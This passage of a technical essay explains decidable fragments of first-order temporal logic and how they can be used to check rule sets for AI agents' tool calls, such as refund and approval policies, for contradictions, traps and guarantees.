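The other direction is harder because the snapshots for different steps may contain different numbers of values of each type. A snapshot with one closed ticket may follow one with three tickets that must all become closed. Mamouras (2009), in *First-order Temporal Logic with Fixpoint Operators over the Natural Numbers*, describes the remedy as "blowing up" the snapshots by adding copies of their values. In a logic without equality, a copy that takes part in the same events as the original does not change the truth of any formula. Every snapshot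 can therefore have as many values of each type as the runs need, and each value of the finished trace follows one run. The construction fails for formulas with equality because they can detect copies.

It would also fail without monodicity, because the surrogate for P approve(s, n) takes two arguments, and runs of single values do not determine which pairs of a stock and a number satisfy it.

### Rules 3 and 4 by hand

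We can use the procedure to check whether an agent that obeys rules 3 and 4 can ever issue a refund. The goal is ∃x F refund(x). Both rules have the form "for every x, always", so the formula after G must be true of every ticket at every step. For one ticket at one step, four facts matter: whether someone closed it earlier, whether someone closes it now, whether it receives a refund now, and whether it receives one now or later. We don't list G ¬refund(x) separately because it is the negation of the last fact.

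Four yes-or-no facts have sixteen combinations. Rule 3 excludes those with a refund now but no earlier closing, and rule 4 excludes those with a closing now and a refund now or later. A refund now also counts as a refund "now or later". Seven types remain:

| Type | Closed earlier | Closes now | Refund now | Refund now or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | No | No | No | No |
| Open, refund to come | No | No | No | Yes |
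| Closing | No | Yes | No | No |
| Closed | Yes | No | No | No |
| Closing again | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Closed, refund to come | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Refunding | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Refunding is consistent as a description of a single step, so the contradiction must come from the runs. Two conditions connect neighbouring steps. "Closed earlier" is "no" at step 0. At each later step, it is "yes" exactly when "closed earlier" or "closes now" is "yes" at the previous step. "Refund now or later" is "yes" exactly when there is a refund now or this column is "yes" at the next step.

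The type directly before Refunding must have a "yes" for "refund now or later" and a "yes" for either "closed earlier" or "closes now". Only "Closed, refund to come" and Refunding itself meet both conditions. These are also the only two types that can come directly before "Closed, refund to come". Neither can occur at step 0, because nobody has closed anything before then, so no run reaches them.

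A ticket that starts as "Open, refund to come" can't receive its refund either. Its next type must again have no earlier closing and a refund to come, so it keeps the same type for the rest of the session.

The four types that remain usable are Untouched, Closing, Closed and Closing again. The goal requires some ticket at step 0 to have a refund now or later, but none of these types contains one. No quasimodel therefore exists, so refunds are a dead action.

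If the author deletes rule 4, a ticket can close and be refunded later. There is then a two-step quasimodel in which the only ticket closes at step 0 and is Refunding at step 1. The procedure can turn this quasimodel into the session {close(t7)} {refund(t7)} and show it to the author.

The contradiction is easier to see if we state rule 4 in terms of what happened before the refund instead of what happens after the closing: ∀x G (refund(x) → ¬close(x) ∧ ¬P close(x)). This formula is equivalent to the original. Together with rule 3, it requires every refunded ticket to have been closed earlier and not to have been closed earlier, so no type contains a refund.

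The same approach finds the trap with the double charge. An automaton that records whether the agent has closed a ticket and whether the ticket still needs a refund can reach a state where both are true, and no continuation from that state satisfies the rules. Tracking a single ticket is enough because neither of the two rules involved makes how one ticket is handled depend on another.

### Why the search ends

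A rule set of length n has at most about 2ⁿ types, and the number of state candidates is exponential in the number of types. For instance, the seven types above have 127 non-empty subsets. Since there are finitely many state candidates, a long enough quasimodel has to repeat one.

On finite traces, the procedure can shorten a quasimodel that repeats a state candidate. Suppose the same state candidate occurs at steps 4 and 9. The procedure can delete steps 5 to 9 and join the beginning of any run that has type t at step 4 to the end of any run that has type t at step 9. The joined run still meets its requirements, because equal types contain the same requirements on the future and the same facts about the past. Repeated cuts leave a quasimodel in which no state candidate occurs twice. Artale and colleagues conclude that a satisfiable rule set has a finite trace of at most doubly exponential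 length, around 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

According to *Combining Spatial and Temporal Logics* (2011), Hodkinson, Wolter and Zakharyaschev show how to extract from any quasimodel one that has a finite beginning followed by a finite sequence that repeats forever. An algorithm can search for these two finite sequences instead of an infinite trace, provided it also checks that every event required to happen eventually does so within the repeating sequence if it has not happened before.

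The algorithm guesses one state candidate after another and, instead of storing the whole sequence, keeps only three in memory: the current one, its neighbour and the one at which the loop starts. Each candidate has at most exponential size, and a counter for doubly exponentially many steps needs only exponentially many digits, so exponential memory suffices. *Metric Temporal Extensions of DL-Lite and Interval-Rigid Names* (2018) describes this method for a related family of temporal logics.

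Hodkinson, Wolter and Zakharyaschev gave three proofs of decidability. One translates the temporal problem into monadic second-order logic, a decidable logic that can quantify over sets of time points. Another analyses quasimodels over the natural numbers directly, and a third builds a model from pieces in finitely many steps. All three reduce the temporal problem to satisfiability in a part of ordinary first-order logic.

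### The part inside each step

Monodicity alone does not make satisfiability decidable. A formula without temporal operators is monodic, so the fragment contains all of first-order logic, which is undecidable. In the procedure, the difficulty appears when the algorithm has to determine whether a state candidate is realisable. The formulas that describe a single step must therefore belong to a decidable class as well. Several classes are available:

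- **One variable.** Every formula uses only x, possibly with several quantifiers. Rules 1, 3 and 4 belong here once one-place events have replaced the full calls.
- **Two variables.** Formulas may use events with two arguments but only two variable names, although they can reuse each name. The rule about signatures belongs here.
- **One-place predicates.** Formulas may use any number of variables, but no event has more than one argument.
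- **Guarded formulas.** Every quantifier comes with an event that mentions all the variables in its scope, as signs(y, x) does in the rule about signatures. Calls may have many arguments, and formulas may use many variables. The packed fragment is a more generous version that allows a combination of events as the guard.

*Efficient First-Order Temporal Logic for Infinite-State Systems* calls a restriction of this kind the easiest route to decidability, and notes that adding equality or function symbols to the monodic fragment generally means it is no longer even recursively enumerable. Mamouras names three more classes defined by quantifier order, such as the Bernays–Schönfinkel class, where every "there is" comes before every "for every". He also proves that, for infinite traces and formulas without equality, if an algorithm can decide the first-order part with exponential memory, then one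 can decide the monodic logic with exponential memory too. The same holds for doubly exponential time.

The table gives the complexity of satisfiability for the main combinations. EXPSPACE means exponential memory, 2EXPSPACE doubly exponential memory, and 2EXPTIME doubly exponential time. NEXPTIME contains the problems for which an algorithm can guess a solution and check it in exponential time. Every entry is exact, meaning the problem is also as hard as any in its class.

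| Monodic rules | Traces | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One variable, two variables, or one-place predicates | Infinite | EXPSPACE |
| The same | Finite, of any length | EXPSPACE |
| The same | At most k steps | NEXPTIME |
| The same, with an operator for "n steps from now" | Infinite | 2EXPSPACE |
| Packed | Infinite | 2EXPTIME |
| Packed, with a fixed limit on variables or on arguments | Infinite | EXPSPACE |

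In *On the computational complexity of decidable fragments of first-order linear temporal logics*, Hodkinson, Kontchakov and colleagues (2003) proved that the one-variable case needs exponential memory even if G is the only temporal operator. The abstracts in *Monodic fragments of predicate temporal logic* also give their results for the operator "n steps from now" and for the packed fragment. The operator raises the complexity because an author can write n in binary. The number in "1,000 steps from now" takes ten binary digits, whereas without the operator the rule needs a thousand copies of X. Adding time to the packed fragment doesn't raise its complexity class, because its first-order part already needs doubly exponential time.

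These are worst cases, and the formulas that cause them differ from ordinary agent rules. Artale and colleagues prove the lower bound on finite traces by encoding a tiling problem with a formula that requires, at every step, some value that has a certain mark at that step and never again. Each step therefore needs a new value, and n further one-place events serve as the digits of a binary counter. Rules 1, 3 and 4 contain no "there is" after G once one-place events have replaced the full calls, so they cannot force new values to appear in this way, although a rule such as "somebody must sign every refund" can.

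### Sessions with a known maximum length

Allowing only finite traces leaves the complexity unchanged, but limiting them to at most k steps lowers it to NEXPTIME, even if k is written in binary. An algorithm guesses at most k state candidates and, for each type at each step, one run that passes through it there. It then checks that the state candidates are realisable, that each run satisfies the temporal formulas in its types, and that the rules are true at step 0. Although k can be exponentially large in the length of the input, the guess is still only exponentially long.

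Limiting the number of steps also limits the number of values a trace needs. For formulas with two variables or only one-place predicates, Artale and colleagues prove that a satisfiable rule set has a trace with at most Tᵏ · 2ᵀ values, where T is the number of types and k is the number of steps. There are at most Tᵏ possible runs, and the factor 2ᵀ allows for the copies that the snapshots need. With seven types and three steps, the bound is 43,904, although the session that closes and refunds t7 needs only one value. Replacing every quantifier with a list of that many values would be a poor way to check such a rule set.

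The bound also removes a difficulty with infinite domains. If a finite session can obey a rule set in these classes, then a finite session with finitely many values can obey it too. The endless chain of superiors from the previous section does not contradict this, because its second rule uses three variables and a two-place predicate. On infinite traces, however, even a one-variable rule can require an infinite domain. The formula G ∃x (open(x) ∧ ¬P open(x)) requires every step to open a ticket that was not opened before. A session of ten steps can obey it with ten tickets, but an infinite trace needs infinitely many.

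### A proof with automata

In 2024, a more direct proof of decidability appeared for finite sessions. Geatti, Gianola and Gigante (2024), in *A general automata model for first-order temporal logics*, define an automaton that reads a session step by step and uses the surrogate predicates as its memory. For rule 3, the memory is the set of tickets that someone has closed earlier. Each step updates it as follows, where the prime marks the memory after the step:

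closedBefore′(x) ↔ closedBefore(x) ∨ close(x)

For rule 4 in its original form, the memory contains a promise about the future. The automaton guesses for which tickets the promise noRefund(x) holds, and each step must satisfy:

noRefund(x) ↔ ¬refund(x) ∧ noRefund′(x)

A memory predicate has as many places as its temporal subformula has free variables. For arbitrary FO-LTL, the memory can therefore contain relations between values, such as the grid of tickets in the previous section, and no algorithm can decide in general whether the automaton accepts at least one session. For a monodic formula, every memory predicate has at most one place. Two tickets that satisfy the same predicates are then interchangeable, so the automaton only has to store which combinations of predicates occur, not which tickets satisfy them.

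With m one-place memory predicates there are 2ᵐ combinations. Each state of the automaton has one yes-or-no entry per combination, so the automaton has finitely many states. The combinations serve as types, and sets of combinations serve as state candidates. A program can search the automaton for a path to an accepting state if it can decide the first-order questions that arise at each transition. As with quasimodels, the argument applies only to formulas without equality.

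The original result also covers infinite traces and timelines such as the rational and real numbers. For finite sessions, however, the new proof doesn't depend on Julius Richard Büchi's 1962 theorem on monadic second-order logic. Geatti and colleagues also show that formulas with only past operators produce deterministic automata, in which each session leads to exactly one memory. Rules 1 and 3 have this form if "always" means "at every step so far" and the automaton evaluates them at the end of the session. For these rules, the memory is a list of the accounts that earlier lookups returned and the tickets that the agent has closed, which a policy engine needs at run time anyway.

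### Indirect names, fixed tables and counting

Rules often refer to values indirectly, as in "the owner of account x" or "the agent on duty". Such phrases can put a formula outside the decidable fragments even if it has only one free variable.

A function such as owner(x) is rigid if its result is the same at every step and flexible if its result can change. Hussak (2008), in *Decidable cases of first-order temporal logic with functions*, studied both kinds in monodic formulas with only one-place predicates and no equality. Satisfiability remains EXPSPACE-complete with flexible functions, but the logic is no longer recursively enumerable with a single rigid function. The subformula P notified(owner(x)) contains only one variable, but a rigid owner function permanently links each account to a person, just as a fixed two-place table does. Hussak restores decidability for rigid functions by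 requiring that no two distinct terms contain variables bound by the same quantifier, so a formula cannot use both x and owner(x) under the same "for every x".

An author can still get useful answers by letting the table change. Consider the rule that a refund to account x requires earlier verification of its owner:

∀x G (refund(x) → ∃y (owns(y, x) ∧ P verified(y)))

The formula is monodic and uses two variables. Without the condition that ownership never changes, the checker considers all the real sessions as well as sessions in which accounts change hands between steps. If it finds that refunds are a dead action or that the rules imply a guarantee, that result therefore also holds for fixed ownership. If it finds a session that contains a refund or violates a guarantee, the author must check whether the session depends on a change of owner.

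*Decidability in First-Order Modal Logic with Non-Rigid Constants and Definite Descriptions* (2025) studies constants such as "the agent on duty", which can refer to different people at different steps, and descriptions such as "the person who opened ticket x". According to the paper, nobody had considered temporal monodic fragments with these features beyond the one-variable case. It proves a decidability result for finite timelines with expanding domains, where new values can appear but none can disappear.

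Counting can also lead to undecidability. Two-variable first-order logic remains decidable when its formulas can count, for example by stating that exactly three values have a property. *Fusions of One-Variable First-Order Modal Logics* (2026) proves that the monodic logic built on this class can still be undecidable. The proof uses a one-to-one correspondence to force two predicates to apply to equally many values, then encodes polynomial equations in whole numbers. The theorem concerns modal logic over a particular class of finite structures, so it does not directly settle the case of agent traces. It does show that a decidable first-order class does not always give a decidable monodic logic. A rule author who needs to count also cannot rely on Mamouras's theorem, which assumes formulas without equality.

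### Two values at once

Rule 2 requires an approval of the same stock and the same number of shares. A natural attempt to make it monodic checks the two arguments separately:

- ∀s G (∃n sell(s, n) → P ∃n approve(s, n))
- ∀n G (∃s sell(s, n) → P ∃s approve(s, n))

Both formulas follow from rule 2 but are weaker. Suppose a manager approves the sale of 100 shares of stock A and 500 shares of stock B. If the agent then sells 500 shares of A, it obeys both formulas, because it has earlier approvals for stock A and for the number 500. It still breaks rule 2, because nobody approved that combination.

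No monodic formula that avoids naming particular stocks or numbers can express rule 2. Suppose two sessions both begin with approve(A, 100) and approve(B, 500) in a single step. In one session, the next step contains sell(A, 100) and sell(B, 500), which rule 2 permits. In the other, it contains sell(A, 500) and sell(B, 100), which rule 2 forbids. Within each session, 100 and 500 play symmetrical roles, so they have the same type at every step. Exchanging them in the second step turns one session into the other. A monodic formula can carry only the types of single values from one step to another, so it is true of both sessions or false of both. Adding equality doesn't help, since the exchange also preserves which values are equal.

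An author can sometimes avoid the problem by treating each combination of a stock and a number as one value, an order o. Rule 2 then becomes ∀o G (sell(o) → P approve(o)), which has the same form as rule 1. This works as long as every rule treats the order as a whole. Suppose another rule forbids selling a stock after a trading halt:

∀s G (halt(s) → G ¬∃o (sell(o) ∧ stock(o, s)))

The formula is monodic, but each order must keep the same stock from approval to sale. The rule set therefore needs a fixed table of orders and stocks, which puts it outside the decidable fragments. If the author lets the table change, the procedure halts again, but it may report that a sale is possible based on a session in which an approved order for one stock later becomes an order for another.

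## Rules that match several values: universal rules and small domains

Rule 2, on approved sales, isn't monodic, so the quasimodel method can't check it. But it is a universal rule, meaning that all its quantifiers are "for every" and come at the front, outside the temporal operators.

∀s ∀n G (sell(s, n) → P approve(s, n))

A universal rule can compare any number of values across time, but it can't require another value to exist. The undecidable grid of tickets depended on such a requirement, since every ticket had to have a next one. Universal rules only restrict the values that occur in a session. A program can therefore check them with a small, fixed set of values, over which FO-LTL reduces to propositional temporal logic.

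### Discarding values

Suppose a session obeys rule 2 and contains sales of a thousand different stocks. We choose one sale, of 100 shares of stock A, and delete every event that mentions another stock or another number. We keep every step, even those that are now empty. The remaining session still obeys rule 2, because it still contains the approval of 100 shares of A, and the rule requires nothing for the deleted sales.

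The same argument works for any set of universal rules and any goal of the form ∃y₁ … ∃yₘ ψ, where ψ has no quantifiers. Suppose some trace obeys the rules and reaches the goal.

1. Choose values for y₁, …, yₘ that make ψ true at step 0. These values are the witnesses.
2. Let K contain the witnesses and every value that the rules or the goal name, such as t7. If there are none, put any one value into K.
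3. Delete every event that has an argument outside K, and make K the new domain. Keep all the steps.

The deletion doesn't change the truth value, at any step, of a formula without quantifiers whose variables stand for values in K. This holds for single events because the deletion keeps every event whose arguments lie in K, and for equations because they don't depend on events. The truth of a formula built with "not", "and", "or" or "if … then" depends only on the truth of its parts. The truth of a formula built with a temporal operator depends only on the truth of its parts at various steps, and the deletion removes no steps. The witnesses therefore still make ψ true. Each rule was true for every choice of values from the old domain, which includes K, so each rule is still true.

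If the rules and the goal name c values and the goal has m witnesses, a domain of m + c values is enough (or one value if m and c are both zero). Kuperberg and colleagues prove this for infinite traces and future operators, extending a result that Ramsey published for ordinary first-order logic in 1930. Their theorem also allows "for every" inside a temporal operator, as in F ∀x ¬open(x), "at some point no ticket is open". The only restriction is that, once all negations stand directly before events or equations, every "there is" must be at the front of the formula. Their paper doesn't cover P, S or finite traces, but the argument above does, because it deletes only events and keeps every step.

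The argument works only for rules without functions, because if a rule mentions owner(x), K must also contain the owner of each of its values, then the owner's owner, and so on. The domain must be the same at every step, since otherwise a "for every" in front of G would cover only the values present at step 0. The rules must also allow steps without calls, because the deletion can empty a step. Traces with exactly one call per step do not meet this condition and need separate treatment.

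### Grounding

Once the values are fixed, a program can replace each rule by its instances. Over the values a and b, rule 2 turns into four formulas, one for each choice of s and n. The instance for s = a and n = b is

G (sell(a, b) → P approve(a, b))

This formula contains no variables, so sell(a, b) and approve(a, b) can be treated as propositions. The conjunction of all instances is a formula of propositional temporal logic, and standard algorithms can test whether it is satisfiable.

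A rule with k variables has dᵏ instances over d values. Ten rules with three variables each give 10 · 4³ = 640 formulas over four values and 10,000 over ten. AWS limits a policy engine to 25 temporal policies with at most three temporal operators each, and 25 rules with three variables each give 5,400 formulas over six values. Giving the variables types reduces these numbers. If s ranges only over stocks and n only over numbers, two stocks and two numbers give four instances of rule 2 instead of sixteen.

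If the number of variables per rule is limited, the number of instances is polynomial in the length of the rule set, so the whole check stays in PSpace, as for propositional rules, whereas monodic rules need exponential memory in the worst case. Without that limit, grounding can make the formula exponentially longer, and the method then needs exponential memory. Kuperberg and colleagues show that some formulas require this much memory even over a domain of at most two values, where satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete if quantifiers may nest to any depth, although their formulas may mix universal and existential quantifiers. The exponential-time bound for universal constraints in *On the feasibility of checking temporal integrity constraints* is consistent with the PSpace result for a limited number of variables, since an algorithm that halts and uses polynomial memory runs in at most exponential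 time.

Two witnesses may be the same value. If the rules contain no equations, the program can still treat all names as standing for different values, because adding copies of a value doesn't change whether such rules hold. Otherwise, it also has to try the cases in which several names stand for one value.

### Quotes, approvals and sales

Negating a universal rule changes each "for every" at the front of the rule to a "there is" in the same position. The negation therefore has the form of a goal, with one witness per variable, so one procedure can check satisfiability, implication and dead actions.

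Suppose an author adds a rule that an approval needs an earlier quote for the same stock:

∀s ∀n G (approve(s, n) → P quote(s))

Together with rule 2, this should guarantee that the agent never sells a stock without an earlier quote for it:

∀s ∀n G (sell(s, n) → P quote(s))

To test this, a program looks for a trace that obeys the two rules and breaks the guarantee. The negated guarantee is ∃s ∃n F (sell(s, n) ∧ ¬P quote(s)). It has two witnesses, a stock s₀ and a number n₀, and the rules name no values, so one stock and one number are enough. With types, each rule has a single instance:

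- G (sell(s₀, n₀) → P approve(s₀, n₀))
- G (approve(s₀, n₀) → P quote(s₀))
- F (sell(s₀, n₀) ∧ ¬P quote(s₀))

The three formulas contradict each other for the same reason as in the chain from transfers back to balance lookups. The guarantee therefore holds for any number of stocks and any number of shares, although the program checked only one of each.

A failed implication produces an equally small counterexample. The two rules don't guarantee, for example, that each approval covers only one sale. Negating ∀s ∀n G (sell(s, n) → ¬sell(s, n) S approve(s, n)) again gives two witnesses, and the program finds the session {quote(s₀)} {approve(s₀, n₀)} {sell(s₀, n₀)} {sell(s₀, n₀)}.

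The guarantee may even contain a "there is" under "earlier", which the rules may not. Suppose a company lets its finance director, whom the rules name as fd, approve all payments: ∀y ∀i G (pay(y, i) → P approve(fd, i)). Does this imply that somebody has approved every invoice that gets paid? The negated guarantee is

∃y ∃i F (pay(y, i) ∧ ∀z ¬P approve(z, i))

Negating "somebody approved it" gives "for every z, z did not approve it", which the theorem of Kuperberg and colleagues allows. The domain needs only a payer, an invoice and fd, and setting z to fd gives the contradiction.

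### Continuing a session that has already begun

The small-domain argument also lets a program check whether a given session can still continue without breaking a universal rule. As in the propositional case, the program writes the past steps as a formula, which here names every value in them. If a lawful continuation introduces new accounts, deleting the events with those accounts leaves another lawful continuation. The program therefore only has to consider continuations whose values already appear in the session or are named in the rules.

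In the trap with the double charge on ticket t7, both rules involved are universal, so each has one instance, for t7:

- G (double(t7) → F refund(t7))
- G (close(t7) → G ¬refund(t7))

Once the customer has reported the double charge and the agent has closed t7, the propositional test finds no continuation that satisfies the rules. For universal rules, a monitor can therefore report a permanent violation as soon as it arises. Bauer and colleagues proved that no monitor can do this for their whole language.

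Searching for such traps before any session starts is harder. Consider a rule that the agent must refund every double charge at the next step, and another that it may refund only one ticket per step:

- ∀x G (double(x) → X refund(x))
- ∀x ∀y G (refund(x) ∧ refund(y) → x = y)

These rules name no values, so a single ticket is enough to show that they are satisfiable. A single ticket also creates no trap, because the agent can always refund it at the next step. But if two customers report double charges at the same step, no continuation obeys both rules. Deleting one of the two tickets would remove the trap, so the argument that bounds the domain for satisfiability does not bound it for traps. A search over a fixed number of tickets may miss traps that need more.

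### Fields that a rule leaves open

The main weakness of universal rules is that policies rarely mention every field of a call. In AWS's version of rule 2, the pattern for the earlier approval names the resource, the stock, the number of shares and the outcome. Suppose the approval event also records who approved the sale. Written out in full, the rule is then

∀s ∀n G (sell(s, n) → P ∃z approve(s, n, z))

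The "there is" for the open field stands inside two temporal operators, so the rule is no longer universal. The same problem arises outside tool calls. *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies* (Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, 2014) formalises a clause of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, an American privacy law for financial institutions. The clause lets an institution pass a customer's non-public data to an unaffiliated company only if it has sent the customer a notice of the disclosure or does so within 30 days. In the formula, "has sent a notice" becomes "at some earlier time there is a message m₁ that the institution sent and that contains the notice". The paper checks the rule against logs, where the message either exists or doesn't, but a check before deployment must consider every message that might exist.

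Under a literal reading of Chomicki and Niwiński's theorem on quantifiers inside temporal operators, nearly every rule that binds arguments of tools with many fields falls outside the decidable class.

An open field stops a rule from being universal only when it belongs to an event that the rule requires. "If a transfer to x with some memo takes place, then …" can be rewritten as "for every memo m, if a transfer to x with memo m takes place, then …". A ban also stays universal, since "no refund of x with any amount" means "for every amount a, no refund of x with amount a". Rule 4 is therefore universal however many fields the tools have, but Rules 1, 2 and 3 are not, because each requires an earlier event.

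The easiest remedy is to project away the approver field by replacing approve(s, n, z) with approve(s, n) throughout. This is safe if no rule or goal uses the approver. Deleting the approver from every approval converts a full session to the shorter form, and inserting any fixed name converts it back. Neither change affects the truth of a formula that ignores the field, so the original rule set is satisfiable exactly when the projected one is. After the projection, P approve(s, n) contains no quantifier, and rule 2 is universal again.

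### Argument types without cycles

Projection fails if one rule leaves a field open and another mentions it. Rule 5 does both, since it forbids the payer to have approved the invoice and also requires that somebody did:

- (5a) ∀y ∀i G (pay(y, i) → ¬P approve(y, i))
- (5b) ∀y ∀i G (pay(y, i) → P ∃z approve(z, i))

Dropping the approver would make 5a impossible to state. But a variant of the discarding argument still gives a finite domain.

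Suppose person y₀ pays invoice i₀ in a session that obeys rule 5. If we kept only these two values, we would delete the approval that 5b requires, so we also keep z₀, the first person to approve i₀ (or any one of them, if several did so at the same step). z₀'s approval alone makes "somebody approved i₀ earlier" true for the rest of the session, so one approver is enough for all later payments of the invoice. We don't need to keep anyone else for z₀'s sake, because 5b requires a further person only for an invoice, and z₀ is not an invoice. The resulting domain has two people and one invoice, and the session {approve(z₀, i₀)} {pay(y₀, i₀)} shows that payments are possible.

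In the general case, each argument has a type, such as person or invoice, and each variable ranges over one type. Wherever a rule contains P ∃z θ, with no quantifiers in θ, we draw an arrow from the type of every other free variable in θ to the type of z. Rule 5 gives one arrow, from invoice to person. We then keep the witnesses of the goal and the named values. For each combination of kept values for which P ∃z θ ever becomes true, we also keep one z from the first step where θ was true. If the arrows form no cycle, this process ends, and a program can use the rules to compute a bound on the number of kept values.

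Deleting all other values does not change the truth of P ∃z θ for the values that remain. If the formula was true at a step, the kept z still makes it true there, and if it was false, removing candidates for z can't make it true. The rest of the proof is the same as for universal rules. The bound can grow quickly when arrows form a long chain. If the goal supplies four values of one type, and each new value depends on two values of the type before it, the next type needs up to 16 values and the one after that up to 256.

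With a cycle, there may be no finite domain at all. Suppose a support desk records parent tickets, where parent(y, x) means that y is the parent of x, and lets an agent escalate a ticket only together with its parent:

- ∀x G (escalate(x) → P ∃y parent(y, x))
- ∀x ∀y G (escalate(x) ∧ P parent(y, x) → escalate(y))
- ∀x ∀y G (P parent(y, x) → above(y, x))
- ∀x ∀y ∀z G (above(z, y) ∧ above(y, x) → above(z, x))
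- ∀x G ¬above(x, x)

The first rule requires an earlier record of the ticket's parent, and the second requires the agent to escalate that parent at the same step. The last three rules ensure that no ticket is its own ancestor. If the agent escalates ticket x₀, it must therefore also escalate a parent x₁ of x₀, a parent x₂ of x₁, and so on, and no ticket can occur twice in this chain. A trace with infinitely many tickets can contain an escalation and obey the rules, but a trace with finitely many cannot. A search for such a trace through larger and larger finite domains would never end. Whoever wrote the rules presumably forgot to exempt tickets without a parent.

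The arrow from ticket to ticket warns the author in advance. The table applies the same test to some other requirements.

| Requirement on earlier events | Value left open | Arrows | Bound from the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody approved invoice i | Approver | Invoice → person | Yes |
| The institution sent the customer a notice of the disclosure | Message | Institution, company, customer, kind of data → message | Yes |
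| Somebody other than payer y approved invoice i | Approver | Person, invoice → person | No |
| A record names a parent of ticket x | Parent ticket | Ticket → ticket | No |

The domain can be finite even when the answer is "no". For "somebody other than the payer", it is enough to keep the first two distinct approvers of each invoice, because at least one of them differs from any given payer. An author can find such a bound by hand even though the test doesn't supply it.

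The argument also depends on "earlier" staying true once it becomes true, which "since" may not do. Suppose each instalment payment uses up an approval, so that the rule requires ¬∃y pay(y, i) S ∃z approve(z, i), and nobody may approve the same invoice twice. A session with a hundred instalments at different steps then needs a hundred approvers, and a rule that makes the instalments continue forever needs infinitely many. The same can happen when an approval expires after an hour, as every earlier event eventually does in AWS's policies. For "eventually" without a deadline, the argument works on finite sessions if we keep a value from the last suitable step instead of the first, but an infinite trace may have no last suitable step.

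Research on typed logics supports the idea of following arrows between types. In ordinary first-order logic, sentences that begin with all their "there is" quantifiers, followed by all their "for every" quantifiers, have finite models of computable size. Computer scientists call this class effectively propositional logic because grounding turns its sentences into propositional ones. Nelson, Dougherty and colleagues (2012) note in *Toward a More Complete Alloy* that a richer class of sentences has such a bound when the logic has types. *Decidable Fragments of Many-Sorted Logic* (2007) starts from the observation that many verification problems quantify over different types with simple relations between them. Both abstracts concern first-order logic without time, so the bound for open fields under "earlier" rests on the argument about first approvals, not on their theorems. For temporal logic,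 Brunel, Peyras and Chemouil (2021) published *A decidable and expressive fragment of Many-Sorted first-order linear temporal logic*.

### Requirements that apply at every step

Some rules require an event at every step, whatever happened before, for example "somebody must always be on duty". Here the "there is" stands directly under G, and the domain can stay small if the rule looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. Consider a rota on which, at every step, somebody is on duty who will be off duty at the next step:

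G ∃y (onDuty(y) ∧ X ¬onDuty(y))

An infinite trace could use a new person at each step, but two people who take turns are enough. Each person has obligations at only two neighbouring steps, so the person from step 0 can return at step 2, the one from step 1 at step 3, and so on. *A Bounded Domain Property for an Expressive Fragment of First-Order Linear Temporal Logic* (Peyras, Brunel and Chemouil, 2019) uses this way of reusing values to prove a theorem about infinite traces. If a rule is satisfiable and the formula after G has the form ∃y₁ … ∃yₙ ψ, where ψ has no quantifiers and only the temporal operators "next" and "eventually", then the rule has a model whose size a program can compute.

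They also show how little it takes to lose the bound. Suppose that at every step the agent must close a ticket that is still open, and that closed tickets stay closed:

G ∃y ∀x (¬closed(y) ∧ X closed(y) ∧ (closed(x) → X closed(x)))

This apparently harmless rule needs infinitely many tickets on an infinite trace, because no ticket can ever become open again. Peyras and colleagues therefore forbid temporal operators inside "for every" in their largest fragment. They consider this acceptable for describing distributed systems and argue that monodic formulas fit such systems poorly, since messages and network links relate two components across time. However, the restriction excludes rules 1 to 4, which all have a temporal operator inside ∀x or ∀s ∀n. The fragment could describe the agent's environment, but it can't express the argument-binding rules.

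A finite domain also isn't enough to make checking decidable; as Peyras and colleagues point out, a program must be able to compute a bound on the domain's size in advance. In first-order logic without time, it is enough to know that every satisfiable sentence has a finite model, because one program can search for a finite model while another searches for a proof of a contradiction, and one of them must succeed. FO-LTL has no complete proof system, so the second search may fail even when a contradiction exists.

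When a rule set lies outside a decidable fragment, an author can sometimes weaken it until it fits. In an example by Peyras and colleagues, computers form a ring of any size, and each computer that has received a notification may pass it to its neighbour. They want to prove that a notified computer stays notified. The description contains "every computer other than the receiver keeps its state", which has a temporal operator inside "for every". They keep this condition only for the sender and for one computer assumed to violate the claim, replace equality with a relation that the fragment allows, and drop the requirement that the computers form a ring. The weakened description has a bound of five values, and a solver finds it unsatisfiable over five values. Since every counterexample to the original claim would also satisfy the weakened description, this proves the claim for rings of every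 size. If the solver had found a trace, the weakening alone might have made it possible.

*A Bounded Domain Property* reports that specifications often need such changes. A later paper, *Sound Verification Procedures for Temporal Properties of Infinite-State Systems*, reports that these new fragments are not expressive enough for realistic specifications. It proposes three transformations into decidable fragments and proves them sound, meaning that a positive result carries over to the original specification. The proof assistant Coq has checked the proofs.

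### Fixing the values by hand

If no bound is available, a rule author can choose a finite number of values and check the rules for that number. Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi took this approach in *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (2006). They cite the undecidability results for FO-LTL as a reason not to test satisfiability, and ask the policy author for a model of the policy's environment instead. The model is a state machine in which each state lists the facts that hold, such as which reviewer has submitted a review of which paper, and each transition represents an event. A program removes the transitions that the policy denies and then searches the rest for a state that meets a given goal.

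For a fixed goal and a fixed finite domain, this search takes time polynomial in the number of states and the number of values, but the number of states can be very large. A single two-place relation over four values has 16 possible facts, which can combine into 2¹⁶ = 65,536 states.

In the running example, one conference policy lets reviewers submit reviews only for papers the chair assigned to them, and read a paper's scores only after reviewing it. If the chair discovers a conflict of interest after the review is submitted, the reviewer can still read the scores. Checking the policy alone would not find this leak, because it depends on the order of events outside the policy.

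Universal rules are sufficient to find this leak without a fixed number of reviewers. Both requirements have the form of rule 2:

- ∀r ∀p G (review(r, p) → P assign(r, p))
- ∀r ∀p G (readScores(r, p) → P review(r, p))

The intended guarantee is ∀r ∀p G (conflict(r, p) → G ¬readScores(r, p)). Its negation has two witnesses, one reviewer and one paper, and grounding gives the session {assign(r₀, p₀)} {review(r₀, p₀)} {conflict(r₀, p₀)} {readScores(r₀, p₀)}. If the author adds the guarantee to the policy as a rule, the same two values are enough to show that no conference of any size can have this leak.

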